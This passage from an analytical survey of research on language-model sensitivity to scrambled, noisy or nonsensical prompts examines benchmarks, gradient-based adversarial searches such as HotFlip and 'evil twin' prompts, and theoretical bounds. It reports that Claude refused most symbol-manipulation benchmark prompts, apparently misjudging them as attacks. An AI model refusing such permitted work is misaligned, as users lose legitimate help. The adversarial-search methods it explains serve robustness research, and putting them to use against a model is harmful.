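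The question "What is 12 times 15?" illustrates the two snake patterns. It has 20 characters, counting spaces, so it fills a grid of four rows and five columns. On the left, the text runs along the first row and back along the second. On the right, it runs down the first column and up the second. Underscores stand for spaces.

```
What_        W_1s_
21_si        hs2e1
_time        ai_m5
?51_s        t_ti?
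```

The researchers tested three commercial models and five open-weight reasoning models. On average, the transformations lowered accuracy by 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B (the abstract gives 54% as the largest average drop). Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 41.7%, but for a different reason. These seem to be relative drops, since the paper also reports losses of up to 100% on single transformations.

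Breaking words into single characters harmed the models most, while redefining terms did fairly little harm to any of them. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 0% on the zigzag pattern and on problems mixed character by character. Gemini solved 98% of the problems with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical snake, while Qwen3 solved 16% and about 1%. These differences are far too large for the small size of AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, to matter much.

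The researchers think the vertical snake is harder because models learn from text that runs from left to right. Another, simpler reason is that half of the rows in the horizontal snake still read normally, so a model can recover much of the text without decoding anything.

### Refusals and unfinished answers

Claude's low average comes mostly from refusals, which the benchmark counts as wrong answers. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The researchers suggest that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack, but they didn't test this. A model that refused 41.7% of the problems and did as well on the rest as on the original versions would show the same drop. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have decoded the text. Leaving refusals out of the average wouldn't be fair either, because Claude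 refused the kinds of prompt on which other models did worst.

Token limits cause a similar problem. The open-weight models had limits of 65,536 to 128,000 tokens, and a model that runs out gets no credit even if it was close to the answer. But the limits can't explain the worst results. Qwen3 got the vertical snake wrong about 99% of the time, yet its replies averaged about 13,000 tokens, so at most 16% of them could have reached its limit of 81,920. Nemotron-7B scored 0% on the rectangle with an average of 27,000 tokens, so at most 41% of its replies could have reached its limit.

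### Failure to decode or failure to reason

A model may answer wrongly because it misread the grid, or because it recovered the problem and then made a mathematical mistake. Qwen3 does well on the original AIME problems, so its near-zero scores most likely reflect failures to decode the grid. The cause is less clear when a model loses only some of its accuracy, because a long decoding step might also disrupt the reasoning that follows.

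To study that possibility without the decoding, the researchers put several unaltered problems in one prompt, told the models to solve them in order, and measured accuracy on the last one. All the open-weight models they tested, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on later problems. The researchers conclude that a model's earlier reasoning interferes with its later reasoning, and they attribute this to attention.

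The experiment shows that models can do worse without any scrambling, so decoding errors may not explain all of the loss on the transformed problems. It doesn't show how much of that loss comes from the extra text, or that attention is the cause. When given several problems, a model may reason less about each one or reach its token limit. If it needs 15,000 tokens per problem, a limit of 65,536 cuts it off during the fifth. A more direct test would score the decoded text separately, then give the model a correct copy in a new conversation.

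*SyntaxBench* (2026) isolates character-level skills by setting the same tasks on English text and on random strings of equal length. The difference in performance shows how much a model relies on knowing the words. Across 11 combinations of model and thinking mode, it found that character-level reasoning isn't a single ability, so a good score on one task is weak evidence that a model can do the others.

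### Scrambled words

Models have been able to read some heavily scrambled text for years. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues shuffled the letters inside words and asked models to restore the sentences. GPT-4 correctly recovered "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" from a sentence that began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The researchers used recent news so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the sentences.

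They measured success by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) ÷ distance before

If a scrambled sentence is 100 edits from the original and the model's reconstruction is 5 edits away, the recovery rate is 95%. GPT-4 scored above 95% even when every letter in every word could move. Other models did reasonably well when each word's first and last letters stayed in place, but much worse when those letters could move too.

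GPT-4 could also solve problems written in scrambled text. On a set of algebra problems with unscrambled worked examples, fully scrambling the question lowered its accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. The scrambling program did not change digits, which made this test easier than the typo experiments that could also change numbers.

These results are consistent with the later failures on AIME. A scrambled word keeps its letters and its place in the sentence, so the model can often work it out from context. A grid can also remove the boundaries between words, and an AIME problem contains numbers and formulas that a model can't guess from context.

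How much information scrambling destroys also depends on the method. "Form" and "from" share their first and last letters and differ only in the order of the middle ones, so once those are shuffled, only context can distinguish the two words. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that such pairs are relatively rare in a large collection of British English, and that context often makes the meaning clear. The study also trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on scrambled text. They performed close to the version trained on clean text, although shuffling all the letters in a word lost information that was preserved when the first and last letters stayed in place.

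People rely first on a scrambled word's form and turn to context when that isn't enough. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models instead rely mainly on form however badly the word is scrambled. This might explain why some models handle mild scrambling but fail when the outer letters move.

### Learning a distorted language

The tests so far give a model strange text without first training it on such text. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on systematically distorted English, for example by reversing the text or reordering its tokens. Linguists call these impossible languages because they break rules that all human languages seem to follow.

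The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each distorted language than on the undistorted version.

| Distortion | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
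| Part of the text reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker moved four words along | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn possible and impossible languages about equally well. That is nearly true for reversal and for the moved verb marker, but even the largest model had 17% higher perplexity with the fixed shuffle. The random shuffle stayed hard at every model size, as expected, because training can't teach a model to recover word order that the text doesn't reveal. For example, "The earth revolves around the sun" and "The sun revolves around the earth" contain the same words, so a random shuffle can make them identical.

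Model size explains only part of the difference. The smallest Qwen model is about four times as large as GPT-2, and its gap for the fixed shuffle is 21.8% instead of 58.3%. A Qwen model 28 times larger than the smallest one still has a gap of 17.0%. GPT-2 was pretrained on far less text, so the amount of pretraining may matter more than the number of parameters. Low perplexity doesn't show that a model could answer questions in the distorted language.

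### Gibberish that works like a prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for nonsensical strings that have nearly the same effect on a model as a natural prompt. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", they found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

The model first generates 100 replies to the natural prompt. The search then tries to find another string that makes those replies as probable as possible. Like the earlier search for damaging typos, it uses gradients to propose changes and keeps the best one at each step, but it replaces whole tokens. It worked much better when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt than when it started from arbitrary tokens.

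The researchers measure the difference between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In practice, they estimate it from the sample replies:

divergence = average of [log P(reply | natural prompt) − log P(reply | nonsensical prompt)]

The score is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability. The soil string scored 3.7. With natural logarithms, a typical reply is about 40 times less probable after the gibberish (e^3.7 ≈ 40). Because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the difference over a 100-token reply averages about 4% per token.

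GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored much worse, at 19.4. It leaves out the request for two ways, while the nonsensical string contains "aerate soil", "két" (Hungarian for "two") and "ways". A person who knew some Hungarian might well guess the string's meaning, so the result doesn't mean that models understand gibberish better than English.

### How well the strings transfer

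Melamed and colleagues then tested other models on 100 strings found using Vicuna, an open-weight model. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each response answered the original prompt.

| Model | Fully answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Gemini fully answered more of the prompts than Vicuna did. If the strings relied on peculiarities of Vicuna, they should have worked best on Vicuna. The readable fragments therefore probably explain much of the transfer. Giving the models only those fragments would have tested this.

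Model size doesn't seem to affect how well these strings transfer between models in a consistent way. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in their number of parameters, strings found on large models worked well on small ones, but the reverse was less successful. *RLPrompt* (2022) found the opposite with a different search method. One of its prompts, for changing the sentiment of a text, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

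In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small models could translate back into English, then asked other models ordinary questions about them. They included a better control, made by shuffling the original words and inserting exclamation marks. GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of questions about the natural passages, 88% about the garbled ones and 61% about the shuffled ones. On 100 easy arithmetic problems, it scored 95%, 53% and 25% respectively.

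The shuffled text contained all the original words, so the search must have added something useful beyond keywords, perhaps clues about how the words fit together. Even so, GPT-4o lost almost half its accuracy on arithmetic. The garbled version of one problem, about starfish with five arms, still contained every original number.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers. In a comparison of chat replies, these models did about as well as models trained on natural instructions. This is weak evidence that they learned from the gibberish, because they may have learned mostly from the answers. On a set of everyday knowledge questions, Llama-3-8B scored lower after training with garbled instructions (57.9%) than after training with empty ones (60.4%).

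### Fragility

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for nonsensical 20-token strings that make a model write a chosen sentence exactly. A reply with even one different word counted as a failure. For sentences from Wikipedia, the search succeeded on 66% of targets with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of the successful strings from working, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%.

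When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown token, the effect of the natural prompts also changed, but usually less than that of the nonsensical ones. Shuffling the tokens did less harm to the nonsensical prompts than to the natural ones on Pythia, more harm on Mistral, and about the same on Vicuna.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined the role of individual tokens in 208 ten-token strings that each made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing the output. The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace without changing the output, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation.

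After deleting the useless tokens, they tried 10,000 substitutes for each one that remained. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. On average, only about 300 of the 10,000 substitutes worked, so a random replacement would fail about 97% of the time, which is consistent with the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou found. Some tokens were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace.

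### A secret language?

*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that a model trained on English also learns a secret, impossible language that no human learner would acquire. Models do respond predictably to these strings, which are unlike anything in their training data. But a language needs words that keep their meaning in new combinations, and most of these strings stop working after a small change. Rakotonirina and colleagues found traces of such regularity, since replacing a token sometimes changed only the corresponding word in the output. They also found that natural prompts resemble these strings in several ways, including their dependence on the last token.

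A follow-up, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), found the same dependence in small models. Removing the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." changed the model's behaviour more than removing any word. The full stop was also the most influential token in the nonsensical equivalent, which began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". The nonsensical prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones, perhaps because under-trained tokens give the search stronger signals.

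## Mathematical bounds and measurements inside models

The searches for damaging typos and for gibberish prompts both used gradients to find input changes that change a model's output. Gradients can also help limit how much the output could change. If a model's internal representations of two prompts are close together and the gradient is small, the output shouldn't change much between them.

### A limit on how far an answer can move

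*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) treats a language model as a function that maps a hidden state h to log π(y | h), the logarithm of the probability that the next token is y. In the paper's main tests, y is the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Two prompts with the same meaning give hidden states h₀ and h₁ at a given layer, and Δh is the difference between them.

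The gradient g has one entry for each number in the hidden state. Each entry is the rate at which the log probability changes when that number alone changes. For small differences, multiplying each rate by the corresponding difference and adding up the results gives nearly the whole change (a first-order Taylor expansion):

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

The right-hand side equals |g| × |Δh| × cos θ, where the bars mean length and θ is the angle between g and Δh. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so the change can't be larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

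|change in log probability| ≤ |g| × |Δh|, approximately

In the late layers of Llama3.2-3B, differently worded prompts for the same science question gave hidden states about 70 apart. If the gradient there had a length of 0.05, the log probability of the correct answer could differ by at most 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. Since e^3.5 is about 33, the probability itself could differ by up to a factor of 33, for example 90% with one prompt and 2.7% with the other.

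The actual change is usually much smaller, because it reaches the limit only if Δh points exactly along the gradient. A model of this size has a hidden state of roughly 3,000 numbers, and two unrelated directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√3000, or 0.018. If Δh is unrelated to the gradient, the change would be about 0.06 instead of 3.5, which would alter a probability by about 6%.

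The formula isn't strictly a bound either, because its first-order approximation leaves out terms that can grow with the square of the distance. Liu and Chu justify the approximation by arguing that prompts with the same meaning lie close together, but their main finding is that such prompts end up far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

### Do paraphrases drift apart?

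Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets into 12 templates. One template contains only the question, the options and the word "Answer:", while another opens with a statement that the model is a helpful assistant.

In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70. The gradient generally shrank from layer to layer, but the product of distance and gradient tended to rise in every model. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas the image classifier ResNet groups pictures of the same kind of object.

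The comparison with ResNet isn't fair. The researchers first scaled every image vector to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2, but they didn't scale the language models' hidden states, which tend to get longer in later layers. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 apart, while two of length 100 at 30° are 52 apart, even though their directions are more alike. ResNet's final stage also moved pictures of the same kind apart again.

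The product of gradient and distance avoids the scaling problem. If every number in a hidden state doubled and the later layers compensated, the distance would double and the gradient would halve, leaving the product unchanged. A pair of prompts has the same final difference in log probability whichever layer researchers use to calculate the bound, so a larger product in a later layer shows only that the bound is looser there, not that the answers are moving apart.

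One of the paper's checks suggests that the bound predicts sensitivity poorly. When Liu and Chu measured the probability of a random digit instead of an answer option, the bound was higher but the actual change in log probability was lower.

Some evidence does link the bound to prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu compared the bound with an existing measure, PromptSensiScore, which is the average difference in correctness between pairs of templates. If a model answers a question correctly with 9 of 12 templates, 27 of the 66 pairs give different results and the score is 0.41. Within each model family, models with larger average bounds tended to have higher scores. However, each family has only two or three models, which also differ in size and ability.

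*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict whether a model would be sensitive to how a physics problem was presented, using its hidden states from before it wrote anything. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sensitive problem above a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe on a Qwen model scored 0.760 (95% interval 0.675 to 0.838), compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The probe still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its prediction that the model's correctness could explain.

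In a DeepSeek model, a probe that used the spread of hidden states across versions of a problem scored 0.703. So the spread contains information about sensitivity, but ranking problems this way still gets about three pairs in ten wrong.

### Which edits move hidden states furthest

In Liu and Chu's tests, typos usually shifted hidden states the most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. This order fits the Brittlebench results, in which damaged words reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. Liu and Chu's explanation is that typos break up tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

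Moving the instruction about how to answer from the end of the prompt to the beginning had a larger effect than adding a word such as "now" near the end. It isn't clear whether shifting tokens in these ways matters more than replacing them with synonyms. The paper's main text reports that shifting moved hidden states further, but its appendix reports the opposite for every model.

Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in the models' raw scores, called logits, than the question did. This probably exaggerates the template's importance, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities the model computes from them. A template that raised every logit equally would count as a strong influence without changing any answer.

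### Forcing hidden states together

To test whether distance causes sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran a model on two versions of a prompt, A and B. At one layer, they replaced A's hidden state with B's, then ran the later layers as usual. The table shows the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge.

| Where they copied the hidden state | Difference in log probability | Equivalent factor in probability |
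|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The pattern was the same in all 11 models and all four question sets. Liu and Chu take this to confirm that the distance between hidden states causes sensitivity.

But some reduction was almost inevitable, because copying B's hidden state makes A's calculation more like B's, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two can diverge. The experiment shows that the effect of wording passes through these hidden states, but not that the distance itself determines the size of the effect.

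The remaining difference of 0.73 suggests that the researchers copied the hidden state at only one position, probably the last, so the later layers could still draw on the rest of prompt A. If they had copied the hidden states at every position, the later layers would have received the same input and given the same output. The vectors in their formulas are also the size of a single position.

In that case, the bound also leaves out the other positions. Two prompts that end in the same word have the same word embedding at the last position, so the distance there is zero. The formula would then allow no difference between their answers, which is clearly wrong.

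Copying hidden states is impractical as a remedy because it requires running both prompts and makes A's answer resemble B's, even when B's is wrong.

### A bound for chains of thought

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, describe a chain of thought as one calculation repeated K times:

h₁ = f(0, x), and then hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x)

Here x represents the question, which the model reuses at every step, and hₖ is the reasoning state after step k. The researchers ask how far the final state can move if the question changes by δ.

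They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The function 3x has this property, with a multiple of 3. The function x² doesn't, because it gets steeper without limit, and neither does a function that suddenly jumps. For a function of two inputs, the condition is:

|f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)| ≤ γ |h − h′| + C |x − x′|

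The constant γ limits how much of an earlier difference survives a step, and C limits how much the changed question adds at each step. If εₖ is the difference between the two chains after step k, then:

|εₖ| ≤ γ |εₖ₋₁| + C |δ|

Applying this at every step leads to the paper's main theorem:

|ε_K| ≤ [A γ^K + C (1 − γ^K) ÷ (1 − γ)] × |δ|

A is the largest possible value of |ε₁| ÷ |δ|. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1. As the number of steps grows, γ^K approaches zero and the coefficient in square brackets approaches C ÷ (1 − γ). The bound could grow in proportion to the number of steps if γ were 1, and exponentially if γ were above 1.

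Now suppose that an answer stays the same as long as the final state moves by no more than R. With endless steps, a change to the question is certain to be harmless if:

|δ| ≤ R (1 − γ) ÷ C

With γ = 0.75, C = 1 and R = 1, the largest change that is certain to be harmless is 0.25.

The theorem doesn't imply either of the conclusions that Wang and colleagues draw from it. They say that more steps reduce the effect of a change to the question, and that even infinitely many steps can't remove it.

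### Does the theorem show that more steps help?

Rearranging the coefficient makes its dependence on the number of steps easier to see:

C ÷ (1 − γ) + [A − C ÷ (1 − γ)] × γ^K

Under the paper's assumptions, the coefficient rises as the chain gets longer. Since γ^K shrinks as K grows, the coefficient falls only if A is greater than C ÷ (1 − γ). The paper starts both chains from zero, so the only difference at the first step comes from the question, and that difference is at most C |δ|. A is therefore no greater than C, which is smaller than C ÷ (1 − γ) whenever γ is between 0 and 1.

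The proof in the appendix correctly derives a term γ^K |ε₀|, where ε₀ is the difference before the first step, but then mistakenly replaces ε₀ with ε₁ without lowering the exponent to K − 1. Because both chains start from zero, ε₀ is zero and the term should vanish. The published inequality is still true, since an extra positive term only loosens an upper bound, but it doesn't support the claim about longer chains.

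The table shows the published coefficient for γ = 0.75 and C = 1. It would fall only if A were greater than 4.

| Steps | A = 1 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 7.38 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 5.90 |
| 16 | 3.97 | 4.06 |

A value of 10 might be possible if the two prompts put the model in different states before it began to reason. That is plausible for a real model, but the theorem would then need a different starting condition.

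A longer chain can make the effect of a changed question larger, so the problem isn't just a loose bound. For example, the rule hₖ = 0.75 hₖ₋₁ + x satisfies every assumption in the theorem. Adding 1 to x changes the result by 1 after one step, 1.75 after two and 2.73 after four, and the change approaches 4 as the steps continue.

The second conclusion has a different problem, which is that an upper limit above zero doesn't prove that any effect remains. A function that gives the same result for every question also satisfies the assumptions, and changing the question has no effect on it. In real models, some effect probably does remain, since the changed question is still there at every step. The version Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 keeps both the theorem and the claim that more steps help.

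### Do differences fade in real models?

Wang and colleagues estimated γ by treating their inequality as an equation and fitting it to measurements. The values for four models on three question sets ranged from 0.014 to 0.896, all below 1 as they had assumed. γ should be a property of the model, but the estimates for Qwen3-8B were 0.754 on MATH and 0.015 on GPQA. A Lipschitz constant also has to hold for the worst pair of inputs, and that pair can't be identified by fitting typical data.

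When a model reasons in words and two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in a hidden state can make it pick the other token, and the reasoning may then take a different direction. A function with jumps like this isn't Lipschitz continuous.

Altering a chain of thought directly is a better way to test whether differences fade. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered reasoning models' chains of thought in seven ways, at fixed points, on mathematics, science and logic tasks. The models usually recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably.

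This does not clearly support a γ below 1, because the models coped worse when the interference came early. If every step reduced an earlier difference by a constant factor, early interference should do the least harm, because it would have the most steps in which to fade. Expressions of doubt in the chain seemed to help the models recover, which suggests that they detected and corrected errors. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could make a chain more than three times as long.

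### Measured agreement between answers

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, answers became more consistent with more steps. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 11 to 29 instructions for each model and question set. They measured fluctuation as the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum possible value. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. If 12 of 13 instructions lead to one answer and the other leads to a different one, the fluctuation is 0.11.

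| Model | Accuracy on MATH | Fluctuation on MATH | Accuracy on GPQA | Fluctuation on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 17.5% | 0.509 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 26.6% | 0.467 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 0.158 | 28.5% | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2% | 0.097 | 37.3% | 0.214 |

Fluctuation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, although one-step answers were fairly stable, probably because those questions were easy. The researchers then told the models to use a set number of steps, from 1 to 16. As that number increased, fluctuation fell at first and then levelled off.

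This second test is more informative because it deliberately varied the length of the chain. But the models often didn't follow the length instruction, so the researchers grouped answers by the number of steps actually written. They also combined results from all four models. The two reasoning models in the table were the most consistent and probably wrote the longest chains, so differences between models could explain part of the trend.

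The theorem limits how far a hidden state can move, while fluctuation measures whether final answers agree. Answers can agree and still be wrong. Accuracy didn't reliably rise with the number of steps, perhaps because harder questions need longer chains.

Wang and colleagues also derive, for a simplified form of attention, that models with longer hidden-state vectors tolerate less change to the input. In their measurements, the correlation between vector length and fluctuation was 0.229, so length accounted for only about 5% of the variation in fluctuation.

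### How HotFlip chooses an edit

HotFlip, the 2017 method that changed the last letter of "mood" to a "P", uses the same first-order approximation as Liu and Chu's bound, but for finding harmful edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place for that letter. Changing letter a to letter b moves the 1 from one place to the other. If J is the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct label, then:

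estimated increase in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

The two terms are the rates at which the loss changes with the entries for b and a. Suppose that at the last position in "mood", the rate is 0.2 for "d" and 1.7 for "P". Changing "d" to "P" should then raise the loss by about 1.5. HotFlip calculates this estimate for every letter at every position and picks the change with the largest one.

A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single-character substitutions. Testing them all would require running the model 13,800 times, but HotFlip estimates all their effects with one forward pass to calculate the loss and one backward pass to calculate the gradient.

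To combine several changes, the program keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts, recalculates the gradient for each and adds another change. It treats an inserted or deleted letter as a series of replacements, because the letters after it shift by one place. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the search made the news classifier mislabel more than 90% of stories, even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. When the required confidence was 50%, the search changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

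Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at how single edits changed the classifier's internal representation of a word. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral", and after "talk" became "taln", they included "tall" and "tale". The classifier built its word representations from letters, so a small change in spelling could move a word's representation close to that of a different word.

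### Six kinds of noise in small models

Chan and colleagues measured how noise affects the output and hidden states of language models. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models.

The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 model. Output divergence is the edit distance between the outputs for the clean and noisy texts, divided by the length of the longer output. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and it was 3.92 on clean text.

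| Noise | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.514 | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

At a rate of 5%, random characters disturbed the output about three times as much as random tokens. This doesn't mean that a wrong letter is three times as harmful as a wrong token, because the two rates count different things. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, the chance that a five-letter word contains at least one error is:

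1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

A fairer comparison is therefore between 5% character noise and replacing about 23% of the words. Interpolating linearly between the two results for random words gives a divergence of about 0.47 at that rate. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because divergence rises more slowly at high rates. This comparison removes most of the gap between character noise and word replacement.

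Re-splitting probably explains part of what remains. Replacing a token leaves the tokens around it unchanged, but a wrong letter can break a word into several tokens, so one edit gives the model more unfamiliar input. Replacing a space with a wrong character can also join two words.

Loss and divergence rank the types of noise differently. At 30% noise, random tokens gave the highest loss but a much lower divergence than random characters. The loss seems to include the noise itself, which no model could predict, so a high loss on such text is not entirely the model's failure. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even a perfect predictor that knew a random token was coming would have an average loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8, at that position.

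The same effect makes it harder to compare model families. Random tokens raised the loss more for the Qwen2.5 models than for GPT-2, but Qwen's vocabulary is about three times as large, so its random tokens are harder to predict.

Chan and colleagues compared hidden states using a similarity score based on the overall arrangement of two sets of vectors. Character noise and typos lowered similarity most, and shuffling lowered it least. The comparison between random and shuffled tokens is more reliable because neither changes the number of tokens, and the positions still line up.

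### Attention heads

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Chan and colleagues scored all 144 on four functions: attending to the previous token, finding an earlier copy of the current token, finding what followed that earlier copy (known as induction), and copying the token they attend to into the prediction.

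They then checked whether each head spread its attention more or less widely when 30% of the text was noise. Heads with higher induction scores tended to spread their attention more, with correlations from 0.271 to 0.609 depending on the noise. When the tokens were shuffled, heads that normally attend to the previous token tended to show less of this spreading (correlation −0.670). Like Lee and colleagues' measurements of attention to distractors, these figures describe where attention went but don't show that it caused errors.

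Activation patching comes closer to a causal test. The researchers ran the model on clean and noisy text, then inserted one head's output from the clean run into the noisy run. They measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = (patched loss − noisy loss) ÷ (clean loss − noisy loss)

If the loss is 4 on clean text, 8 on noisy text and 7.6 after patching, then patching removes 0.4 of the 4-point increase, a recovery of 10%. Liu and Chu did something similar with hidden states, but this patching replaces only one head's contribution.

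Patching heads with high copying scores tended to recover more of the loss. The correlation between copying score and recovery was 0.736 for random tokens and 0.603 for shuffled ones. A head's layer and the size of its weights may also affect recovery. After Chan and colleagues averaged the results for each head and adjusted for both factors, the correlations were still 0.733 and 0.505.

This suggests that copying matters, but it doesn't prove that disrupted copying causes the damage. A head could have a high copying score and be influential for some other reason. The result with random tokens may also have a simpler explanation. In the clean run, a copying head carries information about the original words, so patching it restores some of the words that the noise removed.

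### Chosen and random substitutions

Chan and colleagues used a version of HotFlip to compare chosen tokens with random ones at the same positions. Their program picked positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and ran the model on every candidate. It kept the candidate with the highest loss if that loss was higher than the original token's.

At 30%, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 11.03 with the chosen tokens and 8.52 with the random ones. This gap is expected because the search was designed to raise the loss. Divergence is a fairer measure because the search didn't optimise it. At 5%, divergence across the six models was 0.24 to 0.26 with chosen tokens and 0.18 with random ones. At 30%, it was 0.61 to 0.64 with chosen tokens and 0.57 to 0.58 with random ones. So the choice of token mattered less when more of the text was damaged.

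The experiment isn't a full worst case, because the program couldn't choose the positions. The original HotFlip chose both the position and the replacement.

The length of the shortlist also had a large effect. With only the gradient's top candidate for each position, the loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates it was 11.65. Part of the difference may come from the program rejecting more edits when it had only one candidate to try. Still, most of the increase in loss came from testing candidates directly, which suggests that the first-order estimate is crude when an entire token changes. This is another reason to be cautious about Liu and Chu's bound, which uses the same approximation across large distances.

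### From small models to larger ones

Researchers often use small models for this work because they need less computing power. The largest model Chan and colleagues tested has about 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest Liu and Chu tested has about 4 billion. The detailed results for attention heads come only from the smallest GPT-2 model.

Larger models may well behave differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open-weight models by splitting each output score into contributions from individual parts of the prompt and from combinations of those parts. They measured how much these contributions changed when the prompt changed slightly.

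Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned on example answers, and in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Putting solved examples in the prompt also lowered it. All four factors mainly stabilised contributions that involved only a few parts of the prompt. Measurements on small models without fine-tuning may therefore overstate how much wording affects a large chat model.

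The MulTypo study measured lost performance and found that instruction tuning could make models more sensitive to typos. Qin and colleagues' result for fine-tuning seems to conflict with this, but they instead measured changes in the contributions to a model's output score.

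## Trials of remedies

GlitchPatch repairs a prepared list of tokens in one model. Most other remedies target a class of changes, so their developers train or tune on some edits and hope the benefit extends to other edits. A fair trial also has to show that performance on clean inputs doesn't drop, and that a simpler method with the same resources wouldn't have worked as well.

### Training on random splits

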